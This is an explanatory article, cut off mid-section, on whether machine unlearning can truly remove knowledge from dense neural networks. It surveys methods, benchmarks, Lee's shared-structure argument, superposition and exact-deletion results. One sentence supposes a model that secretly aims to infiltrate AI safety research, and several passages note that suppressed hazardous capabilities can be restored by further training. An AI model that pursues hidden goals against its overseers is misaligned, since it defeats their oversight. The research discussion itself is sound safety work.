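# Whether Stored Knowledge Can Be Surgically Removed from Dense Neural Networks

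## What removing knowledge from a network means

Machine unlearning is the branch of machine learning that tries to remove chosen knowledge from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Much of the early work responded to privacy law, especially the "right to be forgotten" in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which lets people demand that a company erase their personal data. The aims widened with large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Publishers want copyrighted books removed from them, and safety researchers want to remove knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. People disagree about whether this can be done cleanly and with little computation, and some argue that the way these networks store knowledge makes it impossible.

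### Weights, training steps and deletion

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. Many of the models in unlearning experiments have seven or eight billion of them. A language model takes in a text and calculates the probability that each token (a word or a piece of a word) in its vocabulary comes next. It has no separate store of facts. If it continues "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", that is because its weights make "Paris" a likely next token.

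Training sets the weights. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, write the usual measure of error, the loss, as

loss = −log p(y | x; θ)

where x is a prompt, y is the correct continuation and θ stands for all the weights together. The probability of y is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. A probability near 1 makes the loss nearly zero, and a tiny probability makes it large. In one training step a computer works out the gradient, meaning how much the loss would rise or fall if each weight moved slightly, and then moves every weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss. The next step does the same with other text.

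In a dense network, nearly all weights take part in processing every input, so nearly every weight changes at every training step. Training on a sentence about Paris adjusts the same weights as training on a sentence about enzymes. By the end of training, each weight's value is the sum of a huge number of small changes, most of them from unrelated texts.

A database stores each row in a known place, so someone can delete a row without changing the others. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) argues that a trained model allows no comparable operation, because nobody can point to the place in the weights that a training example occupies. A developer can cleanly delete the example from the training data, but then has to pay to train a new model. Exact deletion exists for some simple kinds of model. For language models, retraining is prohibitively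 expensive, and the survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) describes how the field moved from exact methods to approximate ones that adjust the finished weights.

### Four kinds of target

People who talk about removing "knowledge" may have quite different things in mind.

The narrowest target for removal is a verbatim passage, such as a page of a novel. Researchers usually check for this by giving the model the opening and comparing its continuation with the original. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a set of unlearning tests built on news articles and the Harry Potter books, tests this separately from whether the model can answer questions about the text's content. A model can fail to recite a chapter and still answer questions about its plot.

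A fact about a person is small too, but it can appear in any wording. The standard test for removing such facts is *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), which has 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. Because these people are fictitious, a model can have learned about them only from the test's own training data. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) uses the email addresses, birth cities, phone numbers and driver's licences of synthetic people, and requires that unlearning also hold for paraphrased questions.

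Knowledge of a whole field is harder to define because no list of documents contains all of it. A model may have learned how to make a toxic molecule by combining information from thousands of harmless texts. Safety researchers mostly test for knowledge of a field with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

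The knowledge to be removed can also be a skill. A model that can multiply will multiply numbers that never appeared in its training data, so deleting particular worked examples does not settle whether it can still multiply. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) uses multiplication and division as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous skill, in a model that should still add and subtract. It also uses Korean as a stand-in for a broad body of knowledge, in a model that should keep its English.

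Whether knowledge can be removed may depend on which of these meanings is used. *Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested a common removal method called NPO on the *MUSE* news articles. The score for reciting the articles, which measures overlap with the true text on a scale of 100, fell from 58 to under 3. The score for answering questions about the same articles fell only from 63 to 57, so a test of recitation alone would have made the removal look successful.

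The method can also depend on the target. In *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026) applied an objective designed for hazardous knowledge to toxic language, which is more a tendency than a piece of knowledge. Toxicity dropped by 2–3%, compared with 6–24% for an objective they designed for toxicity. Results also varied between models for the same target. Their own method for hazardous knowledge had the best combined score for forgetting and retention on three models but scored zero on a fourth, Llama 3.1-8B.

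### Two standards of success

Unlearning starts with a forget set, which contains examples of what the network should lose, and a retain set, which contains examples of what it should keep. There are two common ways to judge the result, and it is not always clear which one a paper uses.

Retrain equivalence, which comes from privacy work, requires the unlearned model to behave exactly like a model retrained from scratch without the forget set. Here the forget set is a subset of the training data, and the retain set is the rest. *MUSE* writes the requirement as m(unlearned model, D) ≈ m(retrained model, D) for any measurement m and any body of text D.

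Safety researchers usually want to remove a capability robustly. The unlearned model should do well on the skills worth keeping and badly on the unwanted one, even after someone has tried hard to restore it. For this goal, the forget set is only a sample of the capability, and its examples need not have been in the training data.

A model can meet retrain equivalence and still have the unwanted capability. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch and collected 50-token passages that a model could complete exactly when given the first 25 tokens. They deleted every exact copy of these passages from the training data and trained again from the beginning. The new model still completed about 40% of the passages word for word. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeats the experiment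 with a different model and reports more than 60%.

The retrained model could still complete some deleted passages because near-copies or shorter fragments remained in the data. Others were predictable anyway, such as a run of numbers that counts upwards. When Liu and colleagues also deleted text that shared only shorter stretches with the passages, completions fell to about 1%. The first retrained model satisfies retrain equivalence by definition, because the standard treats that model as the ideal. But it still completes two passages in five, so it would not satisfy a publisher who wants the model to stop reciting them. Bogen and colleagues make the same point with a phone number, which a model might still produce from what it has learned about other phone numbers.

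Removal can also go too far. Fan and colleagues report that models retrained without the forget set still score 33 out of 100 on questions about the deleted news articles and 29 on questions about the deleted Harry Potter books. The measure counts overlapping words, so a plausible guess earns some credit. A model that scores zero is therefore unlike a retrained one. If its loss on the deleted text is abnormally high, an outsider can work out that the text was once in the training data, which is itself a leak if the text is a patient's medical record.

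The retrained model is also not always a good one to copy, because it may make up answers about what it never learned, and a method that imitates it closely will do the same. On *TOFU*, Yuan and colleagues examined a stand-in for the retrained model that had never been trained on the authors in the forget set. Another language model, used as a judge, classified its answers to 74% of the questions about those authors as made up.

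### Suppression, removal and the relearning test

Suppression means that the model no longer shows the knowledge in its answers, but the knowledge is still easy to recover from its weights. Removal means that the knowledge is no easier to recover than from a model that never learned it. We cannot reliably distinguish the two by asking the model questions, because it gives no useful answer in either case.

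The usual way to check whether knowledge has been removed is a relearning test. A tester trains the unlearned model further on a small amount of data, often from the forget set, and measures how fast it recovers the lost performance. Any network with enough capacity can learn the material given enough training, so the tester compares this speed with that of an oracle model, which is trained from scratch without the material to be forgotten. Lee, Foote and colleagues, for instance, trained a small model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and an oracle of the same design on the English alone. After unlearning, they trained the models on Korean for up to 500 steps at several step sizes and judged each model by its fastest recovery. If the unlearned model regains its Korean long before the oracle learns it, the Korean was still in the weights.

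If the target is retrain equivalence, the oracle's training data must exclude only the listed examples. If the target is a capability, the data must exclude everything directly related to that capability, which in the recitation experiment would include the near-copies.

Removing knowledge raises two separate problems that are often confused. One is collateral damage, the loss of knowledge or skills that should have stayed. The other is persistence, which means that the targeted knowledge can still be recovered. Extreme cases show that either can occur without the other. Overwriting all the weights with random numbers leaves nothing to recover but destroys everything else the network knew. A filter that blocks certain answers before they reach the user leaves the weights unchanged, so all the targeted knowledge persists. A low score on the forget set doesn't rule out either problem. Zhang,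 Lin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Negative Preference Optimization* that a model that replies "I don't know" to everything has, in a sense, forgotten very well.

Collateral damage can be easy to miss. Yuan and colleagues show a model that, after unlearning some invented authors, correctly placed the Eiffel Tower in Paris but then repeated the word "work" over and over. What counts as damage also depends on what one chooses to remove. *MUSE* puts the Harry Potter novels in the forget set and articles from a fan wiki about them in the retain set, so the model should lose the text of the books but keep what it knows about the spells. Bogen and colleagues note that removing "Spiderman" could mean deleting only the copyrighted images and leaving the Halloween costumes, or also deleting comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue.

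### The main families of method

Most methods continue training the finished model on a loss that adds a forget term, computed on the forget set, to a retain term, computed on the retain set and weighted by λ. The families of methods differ mainly in the forget term.

**Gradient ascent with ordinary training.** The forget term is the usual loss with its sign reversed, so each step makes the unwanted text less probable while ordinary training continues on the retain set:

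L = −L(forget) + L(retain)

In gradient ascent, the reversed loss has no lower limit, so training keeps changing the weights after the text is already improbable. Zhang and colleagues found that without a retain term, the model soon produces gibberish, a failure they call catastrophic collapse.

**Preference-based methods.** Negative preference optimization (NPO) treats each answer in the forget set as a response to avoid. With p for the probability that the current model gives the answer, p₀ for the probability before unlearning, and β for a setting that controls how far the model may drift, the forget term is the average of

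(2/β) · log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

This loss cannot fall below zero, and its gradient shrinks as p does, which slows the collapse. Fan and colleagues object that measuring against p₀ directs too much of the unlearning at answers the model barely knew. Their variant, SimNPO, drops p₀ and adjusts for the answer's length in tokens, n, which gives the loss (2/β) · log(1 + p^(β/n)).

**Maximizing entropy** means training the model to spread its probability more evenly over the possible next tokens on the forget set. Entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, measures this evenness. It is highest when each token in a vocabulary of size V has probability 1/V, which amounts to a random guess. *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) saves computation by evening out the probabilities of only the most likely tokens.

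**Misdirecting the activations.** Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) counts among the most widely used methods, works on activations, the intermediate numbers that a layer computes on the way to an answer. With h(t) for the activations at token t, h₀(t) for those of the original model, u for a fixed random direction and c for a scale, the loss is

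L = Σ ‖h(t) − c·u‖² over forget tokens + α · Σ ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖² over retain tokens

All forget-set text is driven towards one meaningless point, while α sets how strongly the retain text stays where it was.

Each of these losses scores the output of the model, or of one of its layers, on example texts. None has a term for how quickly the knowledge would come back, so persistence has to be tested separately. The losses do include a term for collateral damage, but the damage remains substantial. In Fan and colleagues' tests on news articles that the model was supposed to keep, the original and retrained models both scored 54 out of 100. The model scored 28 after gradient ascent with ordinary training, 38 after NPO and 40 after SimNPO.

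Results on *TOFU* suggest where unlearning does damage. After a model unlearned 5% of the invented authors with SimNPO, a statistical test on the forget set could hardly distinguish it from one retrained without them. Its overlap score on real-world facts barely changed, from 0.91 to 0.90 out of 1, but its score on the invented authors it was meant to keep fell from 0.98 to 0.54.

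## The argument from shared learned structure

Bruce W. Lee (2025), in *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, argues that unlearning methods fail because of what training builds, rather than because researchers have not yet found the right loss. Lee is the first author of *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, the paper with the tests on Korean and arithmetic. He posted the essay on the forum LessWrong on 28 November 2025, a few months after the paper came out. He describes it as a personal account that relies heavily on intuition, and he leaves some steps of the argument unstated.

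### Lee's premises

Written out, the argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Training changes the weights in whatever way improves prediction. It does not sort what the network learns by subject.
2. The resulting weights support many behaviours at once.
3. What people regard as one capability is a consequence of this structure and has no module of its own.
4. Removing a capability, as opposed to suppressing it, therefore means rebuilding the structure behind it.
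5. The cost of rebuilding grows with how much of the structure has to change.
6. So robust removal from a finished network is expensive.

Lee grants that nobody explicitly thinks of capabilities as discrete chunks. He argues against a milder assumption he finds in the field's approach, that capabilities are separable enough for someone to undo one with far less effort than retraining would take.

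The premise about training nearly follows from the loss, which does not favour keeping chemistry apart from cookery. The premises that weights serve many behaviours and that capabilities lack modules are empirical, and could hold for some networks but not others. The argument depends most on the premise about the damage removal does to other capabilities. That premise is also the least specific, because Lee gives no estimate of how much structure a particular capability uses. If a phone number depends on very little structure, all five premises can be true and removing the number can still do little damage.

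Lee's main evidence comes from relearning tests. He writes that most unlearning methods barely change the weights, so the structure behind the capability survives and a little further training can reconnect it to the right prompts. Building the capability from nothing would take much longer. He adds that unlearned models tend to have weights where a small change sharply changes the loss, so a small update can restore the capability.

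He also compares the weights, loosely, to sufficient statistics. A summary T of some data is sufficient for an unknown quantity θ if, once someone knows T, the rest of the data carries no further information about θ:

P(data | T, θ) = P(data | T)

If a coin lands heads seven times in ten flips, the 120 possible orders are all equally likely whatever the coin's bias, so anyone estimating the bias can keep the count and forget the order. In Lee's view, training on text similarly discards the documents and keeps a compressed form that helps prediction, and no part of that form belongs to one capability alone.

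The comparison illustrates blending well, but it does not show that blending makes deletion difficult. Subtracting one head from a record of seven heads in ten flips leaves six in nine, exactly the record that would exist if nobody had made that flip. This works because each head adds one to the count regardless of the other flips. A training step on a neural network depends on the weights left by all the earlier steps, so its contribution is not a fixed amount that someone could look up and subtract. The analogy leaves out this dependence, which accounts for at least part of the difficulty.

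### From failed methods to an incoherent goal

Lee moves between three conclusions in the essay, and they need very different amounts of support.

The most modest claim is that existing methods do not remove capabilities robustly, and the evidence for it is good. *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective* (2025) describes eight months of work and hundreds of small experiments with different losses, switching off neurons or weights, and changes to how gradients are computed. Almost all the methods raised the loss on the forget set, but further training typically restored the accuracy almost immediately. Lee and colleagues found that a model relearned quickly even after they trained it to match an oracle's outputs.

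The claim that no method can remove stored knowledge with little computation is much stronger. Lee writes, "Existing methods don't work, and I suspect that no method will." A long run of failures does make this more likely. But many of the failed methods work in similar ways, scoring a model on example texts and following the gradient, so their failure is weak evidence about a method that works differently. Ruling out every method would require a lower bound, which is a proof that any procedure meeting the standard must use at least a certain amount of computation, and Lee does not offer one.

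Lee's boldest suggestion is that "the goal itself may be incoherent". The goal is not contradictory if it means producing a model that keeps the wanted skills and relearns the unwanted one no faster than an oracle does, using much less compute than retraining. The oracle's weights already meet the first two conditions, and the third concerns only how quickly someone can reach such weights from the ones they have. Lee's own premise about the compute needed for removal is also hard to reconcile with incoherence, because it treats removal as achievable with some amount of compute.

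A more defensible reading of the argument is that some removal requests may be incoherent. A request to remove a dangerous capability assumes that some part of the network corresponds to it. If a model uses the same structure to write secure code and to find security holes, there may be no fact about which part of that structure is dangerous. The argument would not apply to other requests, such as a request to remove a phone number.

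Other critics doubt the goal of removing knowledge for reasons that would apply even if each fact were stored in its own neuron. Cooper and colleagues, in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, describe fundamental mismatches between what unlearning methods do and what policymakers want from them. Aslam, Khosrowi and Nagshi, in *Learning to Unlearn, Failing to Forget?*, argue that it is unclear whether the methods suit ethical goals such as protecting privacy and reducing bias.

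### Concessions and replies

Lee admits he has no formal argument for why further training must reconnect old structure. He relies on experiments, which keep supporting the claim.

He also accepts that suppression is enough for some threats. A developer could train a model on everything, apply a method that takes little compute, and release the model behaving as if it had never learned the skill. That may be enough when outsiders can only send prompts to a model on the developer's servers, but it offers little protection against someone who downloads the weights and trains them further. Lee has a more demanding case in mind, a model that secretly aims to infiltrate AI safety research. If the model truly lacked details such as where the relevant discussions happen, it could do less harm, no matter how anyone tried to draw the knowledge out.

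His pessimism applies to current kinds of networks. He makes an exception for truly sparse and fully interpretable models, if anyone builds them at the scale of the leading systems. He makes another for networks trained to confine a subject to chosen weights, though developers would have to decide in advance what they might later want to remove.

The essay drew little direct debate, with three comments on LessWrong. People who agree about the failures can still draw a different lesson from them. Five months before Lee's essay, *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective* concluded that most methods merely hide capabilities, and it looked for more precisely targeted ones. *Machine Unlearning Under Retain–Forget Entanglement* (2026) likewise treats shared structure as a problem to manage. Its method first raises the loss on the forget set while protecting the less related examples in the retain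 set, and then adjusts its training steps to limit the harm to closely related ones. Both papers treat the amount of sharing as variable and as something a good method can work around. Neither refutes Lee, since a method can reduce damage without making removal robust.

### Distributed representation and superposition

The idea of shared structure in networks is much older than language models. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) begins with the simplest way to store things in a network, a local representation, which gives each entity its own unit. This is easy to understand because the layout of the network mirrors the knowledge in it. The paper contrasts it with schemes in which entities and units don't match one to one. Hinton's *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (1986) describes concepts as patterns of activity across many neuron-like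 units.

In a local scheme, four on-off units can represent four things, and destroying a unit deletes one of them without affecting the others. In a distributed scheme, where every pattern of on and off stands for something, the same units can represent sixteen things. Destroying a unit then deletes none of them cleanly, but leaves eight distinguishable patterns that could each mean either of two things. Distributed patterns can also overlap when the things they stand for are similar, so what a network learns about horses carries over to zebras. A network that has to predict a great variety of text with a limited number of units benefits from both the extra capacity and the carry-over.

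A layer's activations are a list of numbers, one per neuron, and features can also share those neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treats a feature, meaning some property of the input such as a reference to a particular famous person, as a direction in the space of a layer's activations. Superposition occurs when a layer represents more features than it has neurons. The directions then cannot all be perpendicular, so when one feature is active, others look slightly active too, an effect called interference.

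They demonstrated superposition in tiny networks that squeeze n features, x, through m neurons and then try to rebuild them:

h = Wx
x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column wᵢ of W is the direction for feature i, b is a list of adjustable offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The loss weighted the error on each feature by an importance the researchers chose. With 20 features, five neurons and every feature active all the time, the network represented only the five most important features. As the researchers made the features sparser (more often zero), the network represented more of them, at first by placing pairs in exactly opposite directions. Without the ReLU, the network never represented more than five features, however sparse they were.

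Elhage and colleagues suggest that real networks may be noisy simulations of larger, sparse networks in which every feature has its own neuron, though they warn that it is very unclear how far the toy results carry over. If they are right, this supports Lee's premise that the same weights do many jobs, but weakens his premise that a capability has no separate existence, because the features would be distinct even though they share neurons. Anyone who could recover the larger network could in principle switch off a single feature, which is roughly the exception Lee makes for sparse and interpretable models.

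### Removing one of three features

Three features in two neurons show how interference can turn a removal into collateral damage. Place their directions 120 degrees apart:

w₁ = (1, 0)
w₂ = (−1/2, √3/2)
w₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

Each direction has length 1, and the dot product of any two is −1/2. With the offsets at zero, the network's estimate of feature 1 is ReLU(x₁ − x₂/2 − x₃/2), and the other estimates follow the same pattern. If only one feature is active, at strength 1, the network reconstructs it perfectly, because the other two estimates are −1/2 before the ReLU sets them to zero. If two features are active at strength 1, the network estimates each at half strength. If all three are active at strength 1, they cancel out and every estimate is zero.

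How much this matters depends on sparsity. Suppose there are three features, each active 5% of the time, independently of the others. Of the inputs that contain any feature, about 5% contain more than one. If each feature is active half the time, that share rises to 57%, and superposition is no longer worthwhile.

Now suppose someone removes feature 1 by projecting it out, which means deleting from every activation the part that lies along w₁. In this layout that amounts to switching off the first neuron. The other two directions become

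w₂ → (0, √3/2)
w₃ → (0, −√3/2)

Their length falls to √3/2, about 87% of what it was, and they now point in exactly opposite directions. The activations shrink to

h = (0, (√3/2)(x₂ − x₃))

A later layer can easily correct for the shorter length but not for the opposition, because only the difference between x₂ and x₃ survives. When both features are equally active, they cancel, and the layer gives the same output as if neither were active. Before the removal, the network recovered each at half strength in that case.

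Feature 1 is gone from this layer, and further training of later layers could not recover it from these activations. All the damage is to features that should have stayed. The example therefore supports Lee's account of collateral damage, but it involves no persistence, and he writes mostly about persistence.

The two-neuron example also exaggerates the damage. Projecting out one direction leaves another with √(1 − c²) of its length, where c is the cosine of the angle between them. At 120 degrees, as in the triangle, c is −0.5 and a feature keeps about 87% of its length. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for an enormous number of nearly perpendicular directions, and at c = 0.1 a feature keeps 99.5%. Removing a broad target does more damage. In a layer 4,096 numbers wide, a common size for models with seven or eight billion weights, projecting out a thousand random directions leaves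 a typical random direction with about 87% of its length, the same as in the triangle. Real features are not random, and those with related meanings probably overlap more, so removing a field of knowledge may well damage related knowledge, while removing a single fact may not.

### Skills built on other skills

Capabilities can also depend on the same structure because one skill is built from others. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) studied this in small networks using a task based on parity, which is whether a group of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Each input had 64 task bits and four control bits. When one control bit was on, the network had to report the parity of a fixed group of four task bits, a different group for each control bit. When all four were on, it had to report the parity of all 16 selected bits together.

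The researchers trained 40 networks on the four simple tasks and the combined task together. Within two billion examples, 27 of them learned the combined task, typically after no more than 200 million. None of 40 networks trained on the combined task alone learned it within two billion. A plausible explanation is that an early layer computes the four small parities and a later layer combines them. Networks with only one layer between input and output learned the combined task less often, in 19 runs, and much more slowly. They still did better than networks that never saw the simple tasks, so combining results across layers does not explain the whole benefit.

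Deleting one of the simple parities would probably break the combined skill, but deleting the combined skill could leave the simple ones intact. Anyone who retrained the network would then start with the simple skills that made the combined one learnable. Fast relearning would not by itself show that the combined skill had persisted, because an oracle trained only on the simple tasks would start with the same skills. It is uncertain how common such strong dependence is. Michaud and colleagues call their task fairly contrived and point out that self-driving cars do not need to train on a broad body of text.

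Facts can depend on each other in a similar way. If a model has stored the facts that the Louvre is in Paris and Paris is in France, it can infer that the Louvre is in France. Preventing that inference requires removing one of the two stored facts or damaging the model's ability to combine them. This would be a reason to doubt clean removal even if the network stored each fact separately rather than densely.

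Michaud and colleagues also tested whether unrelated skills can be separated. They trained networks on two combined parity tasks that used different input bits, along with the simple tasks that make up each one, so nothing in the data required the two skills to share anything. They then tried to keep one combined skill and remove the other by pruning neurons, starting with those that mattered least to the skill they wanted to keep. Accuracy on that skill soon fell, but it could be restored with 1,000 more training steps, which are too few to learn the skill from scratch. When they pruned as many neurons as they could without permanently losing the wanted skill, further training could often restore part of the unwanted one too.

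The outcome varied greatly with the network's random initialization. In some networks, the same pruning robustly removed the unwanted skill. Dense networks therefore do not have to entangle two skills, and whether they do may depend partly on chance during training.

A further experiment separated the skills after training. The researchers trained the finished network for another 10,000 steps on the skill they wanted to keep, and added a penalty to the loss:

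λ · Σ_g √(Σ_{i in g} θᵢ²)

Each group g contains the weights into and out of one neuron, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty pushes all of a neuron's weights towards zero together unless the wanted skill needs them. Afterwards the researchers could not recover the unwanted skill, however many neurons they pruned. They had robustly removed it from a dense network without starting from scratch, which counts against the broadest version of Lee's claim. But the network had to keep only one combined skill and could lose everything else, whereas unlearning usually requires removing something specific and keeping the rest.

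The researchers found less sign of separate parts when they tested a language model. They pruned Llama-3.2-1B, which has about a billion weights, to specialise it in Python code. After a moderate amount of further training, deleting components at random worked about as well as deleting the ones that a gradient-based estimate ranked least important for Python. That ranking evidently did not pick out a distinct set of Python neurons, though a better one might. The researchers did not measure the pruned models' other abilities, so the test does not show whether the models lost any unrelated skills.

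Michaud and colleagues leave open whether a model's general ability comes from a large, varied collection of task-specific circuits or from a single unified algorithm. This uncertainty matters for Lee's argument too. If the ability comes from many circuits, someone could in principle transfer the relevant ones to a smaller model and, by the same reasoning, delete one. If it comes from a single algorithm, there may be little to remove without harming the rest.

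### The missing premise

Removing a feature need not damage the others, even when they share all their neurons. In the three-feature network, all three features share both neurons, but feature 1 can be removed by setting the two weights that make up w₁ to zero instead of projecting w₁ out of the activations. Feature 1 then never enters the layer. Features 2 and 3 keep their directions, and when features 1 and 2 occur together in the input, feature 2 now comes back at full strength instead of half.

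This edit works because each feature reaches the layer through its own weights and someone knows which weights those are. In a deep network, the inputs to a layer may also be in superposition, so there may be no such weights to find. The edited network also doesn't match an oracle trained only on features 2 and 3. The oracle could place the two features at right angles and reconstruct both perfectly when they occur together, while the edited network still reconstructs each at half strength. Closing that gap would require moving w₂ and w₃ as well, which is the sort of rebuilding Lee has in mind, although here it only means choosing four numbers.

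Lee's premise about the effort required also confuses the size of a change with the computation needed to find it. A tiny change can be very hard to find if nobody knows where to look, while a huge one can be trivial to compute. For example, Elhage and colleagues point out that one could apply a random linear transformation to a model's word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words, and reverse it in the weights that follow. The numbers would look completely different, but the model would behave exactly as before.

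To complete the argument, Lee would need a reason to think that every way of finding the right change to a trained network takes nearly as much computation as retraining it. Shared storage alone is not enough, because some distributed memories allow exact deletion of one item even though every item is spread over all the weights.

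## Mathematical results on deleting training data

### Deletion by subtraction

Some models allow exact deletion at almost no cost. One of the simplest is a straight line through the origin, y = wx, fitted by least squares. Its best slope is

w = Σxy / Σx²

For the points (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 7), Σx² is 1 + 4 + 9 = 14 and Σxy is 2 + 6 + 21 = 29, so the least-squares line through the origin has a slope of 29/14, or about 2.07. Deleting (3, 7) means subtracting 9 from Σx² and 21 from Σxy. That leaves 5 and 8, so the slope becomes 8/5 = 1.6, exactly the same as refitting the line to (1, 2) and (2, 3). The subtraction doesn't use the remaining points, so it would be just as quick with a billion of them.

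A single slope hardly counts as a memory, but the same trick works on a Hopfield network, a simple associative memory from 1982 that stores whole patterns and spreads each of them over all its weights. Each neuron is either +1 or −1, and a weight connects every pair of neurons. The original storage rule, which *Memory and attention in deep learning* (2021) sets out, adds up one product per pattern:

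w_ij = Σ_p x_i^p · x_j^p

Here x_i^p is the state of neuron i in pattern p. The full table of products for one pattern is the pattern's outer product with itself, so the weights are a sum of outer products. To recall a pattern, the network starts from a damaged version and repeatedly sets each neuron to the sign of its weighted input from the others.

Suppose four neurons store the patterns a = (1, 1, 1, 1) and b = (1, −1, 1, −1). Pattern a adds 1 to all six weights. Pattern b adds 1 to two of them and subtracts 1 from the other four, so the weights are 2, 2, 0, 0, 0 and 0. Subtracting b's contribution from each weight leaves them all at 1, as in a network that stored only a.

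A bigger network works the same way. This rule can store about 0.14 patterns per neuron, according to *Redundancy Maximization as a Principle of Associative Memory Learning in Hopfield Networks* (2025). A network of 1,000 neurons could therefore hold about 140 patterns, and each of its half a million weights would be a sum of 140 ones and minus ones. Each pattern is spread across all the weights, but anyone who knows the pattern can subtract it in a single pass. The weights are then identical to those of a network that never stored the pattern, so no trace of it remains. The deletion doesn't damage the remaining patterns, and it usually makes them easier to recall because stored patterns interfere with one another.

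Spreading knowledge over all the weights therefore does not by itself prevent deletion. Deletion is easy here because the storage rule gives each pattern a fixed contribution that doesn't depend on the other patterns. The same network can lose this property under a different rule. *Efficient and optimal binary Hopfield associative memory storage using minimum probability flow* (2012) describes a rule that stores at least one pattern per neuron by minimizing a loss over all the patterns together. The network is just as dense and holds far more patterns, but its weights are no longer a sum with one fixed term per pattern, so subtracting a fixed term no longer deletes a pattern.

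### Learning from sums

Cao and Yang (2015), in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*, turned subtraction into a general method. They rewrite a learning algorithm so that it sees the training data only through a small number of sums:

model = Learn(Σg₁(x), Σg₂(x), …, Σgₘ(x))

The system saves the sums along with the model. To delete an example, it subtracts that example's terms from the sums and runs Learn again on the results. For the straight line, the sums are Σxy and Σx², and Learn divides the first by the second. Other algorithms need only counts, such as how many malicious programs contain a certain feature. When Cao and Yang tested the method on Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript, retraining took 26 hours and deletion took less than a second.

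The method also works for the last layer of a modern network. Quan, Wu and Montana (2026), in *Exact Federated Continual Unlearning for Ridge Heads on Frozen Foundation Models*, freeze a large pretrained model and train only a linear layer on top of it. They use ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. If f is the list of features that the frozen model computes for an example, and y is the example's label, the best weights for the layer are

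W = (S + γI)⁻¹G, where S = Σ f fᵀ and G = Σ f yᵀ

and γ sets the strength of the penalty. After deletions, the layer matched a retrained one to within a relative error of 10⁻⁹. The order in which examples arrive and leave makes no difference, because the sums come out the same. The guarantee covers only this layer, as Quan and colleagues point out. It does not reach anything inside the frozen model, which is where a language model holds nearly all its knowledge.

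### Why gradient training is different

Subtraction fails for deep networks because each training step depends on the earlier ones, and the three points from the regression are enough to show the problem. Suppose that training starts at w = 0, goes through the points once, and after each point makes the update

w ← w + 0.1 · (y − wx) · x

The point (1, 2) moves w to 0.2, (2, 3) moves it to 0.72, and (3, 7) moves it to 2.172. Training without (1, 2) gives 2.16, so the point's net effect on the final weight is only 0.012. It added 0.2 at the time, but the later steps corrected for most of that. Deleting the point by subtracting the 0.2 recorded in a log of the steps would therefore give 1.972 instead of 2.16.

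In this model, one can still calculate the net effect because each later point shrinks an earlier change by a known factor, 1 − 0.1x². In a deep network, the factor is an enormous matrix that depends on the current weights, so removing an early example changes all the later factors. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues also note in *Machine Unlearning* (2019) that training takes the data in random order and can end at many different solutions. They know of no efficient way to measure what one example contributed to the final weights.

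Cao and Yang anticipated part of this difficulty. For algorithms that learn in repeated steps, they propose removing the example and then resuming training from the current state on the remaining data. In a detector of malicious PDF files, this took 2.4 rounds on average, compared with 42 for retraining. The result matches retraining exactly if the algorithm can only end in one state. If it can end in several, their argument requires that fresh training could have started from the state where training resumes. Deep networks don't meet this condition in practice, because fresh training starts from random weights, which are very unlikely to match those of a trained network. Bourtoule and colleagues object that the method's error can grow without limit unless the algorithm takes few steps.

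Sharded training prepares for deletion by dividing the data into shards, training a separate model on each, and combining the models' answers by vote. Each example affects only one model, so deleting it means retraining only that model. The developer can also add each shard's data to training in slices, saving the weights before each new slice. Retraining can then restart from the weights saved just before the slice that contained the deleted example. With S shards and R slices per shard, one deletion is at best (R + 1)S/2 times faster than full retraining, or 510 times faster with 20 shards and 50 slices per shard.

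The speed gains were much smaller when Bourtoule and colleagues deleted several examples, and the method reduced accuracy. On a simple dataset of shopping histories, eight deletions were 4.63 times faster than retraining, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, 39 deletions were only 1.36 times faster, and the share of photographs with the right label among the model's top five predictions fell by 19.45 percentage points. Accuracy fell because each model was trained on only one shard, a twentieth of the data. Starting from a pretrained model recovers most of the lost accuracy, but the method then cannot delete data used for pretraining.

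This drawback gives some support to Lee's view that networks perform well because of shared structure. Sharding is also poorly suited to removing a capability. If every shard contains some Korean text, removing Korean requires retraining every model. The developer could avoid this by putting all the Korean text in one shard before training.

### The same data in a different order

Each training step depends on the earlier ones, so two models trained on the same data in different orders can end up with different weights. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) examines the consequences for local methods, which use only gradients computed on the forget set. Gradient ascent and SimNPO are local when run without a retain term.

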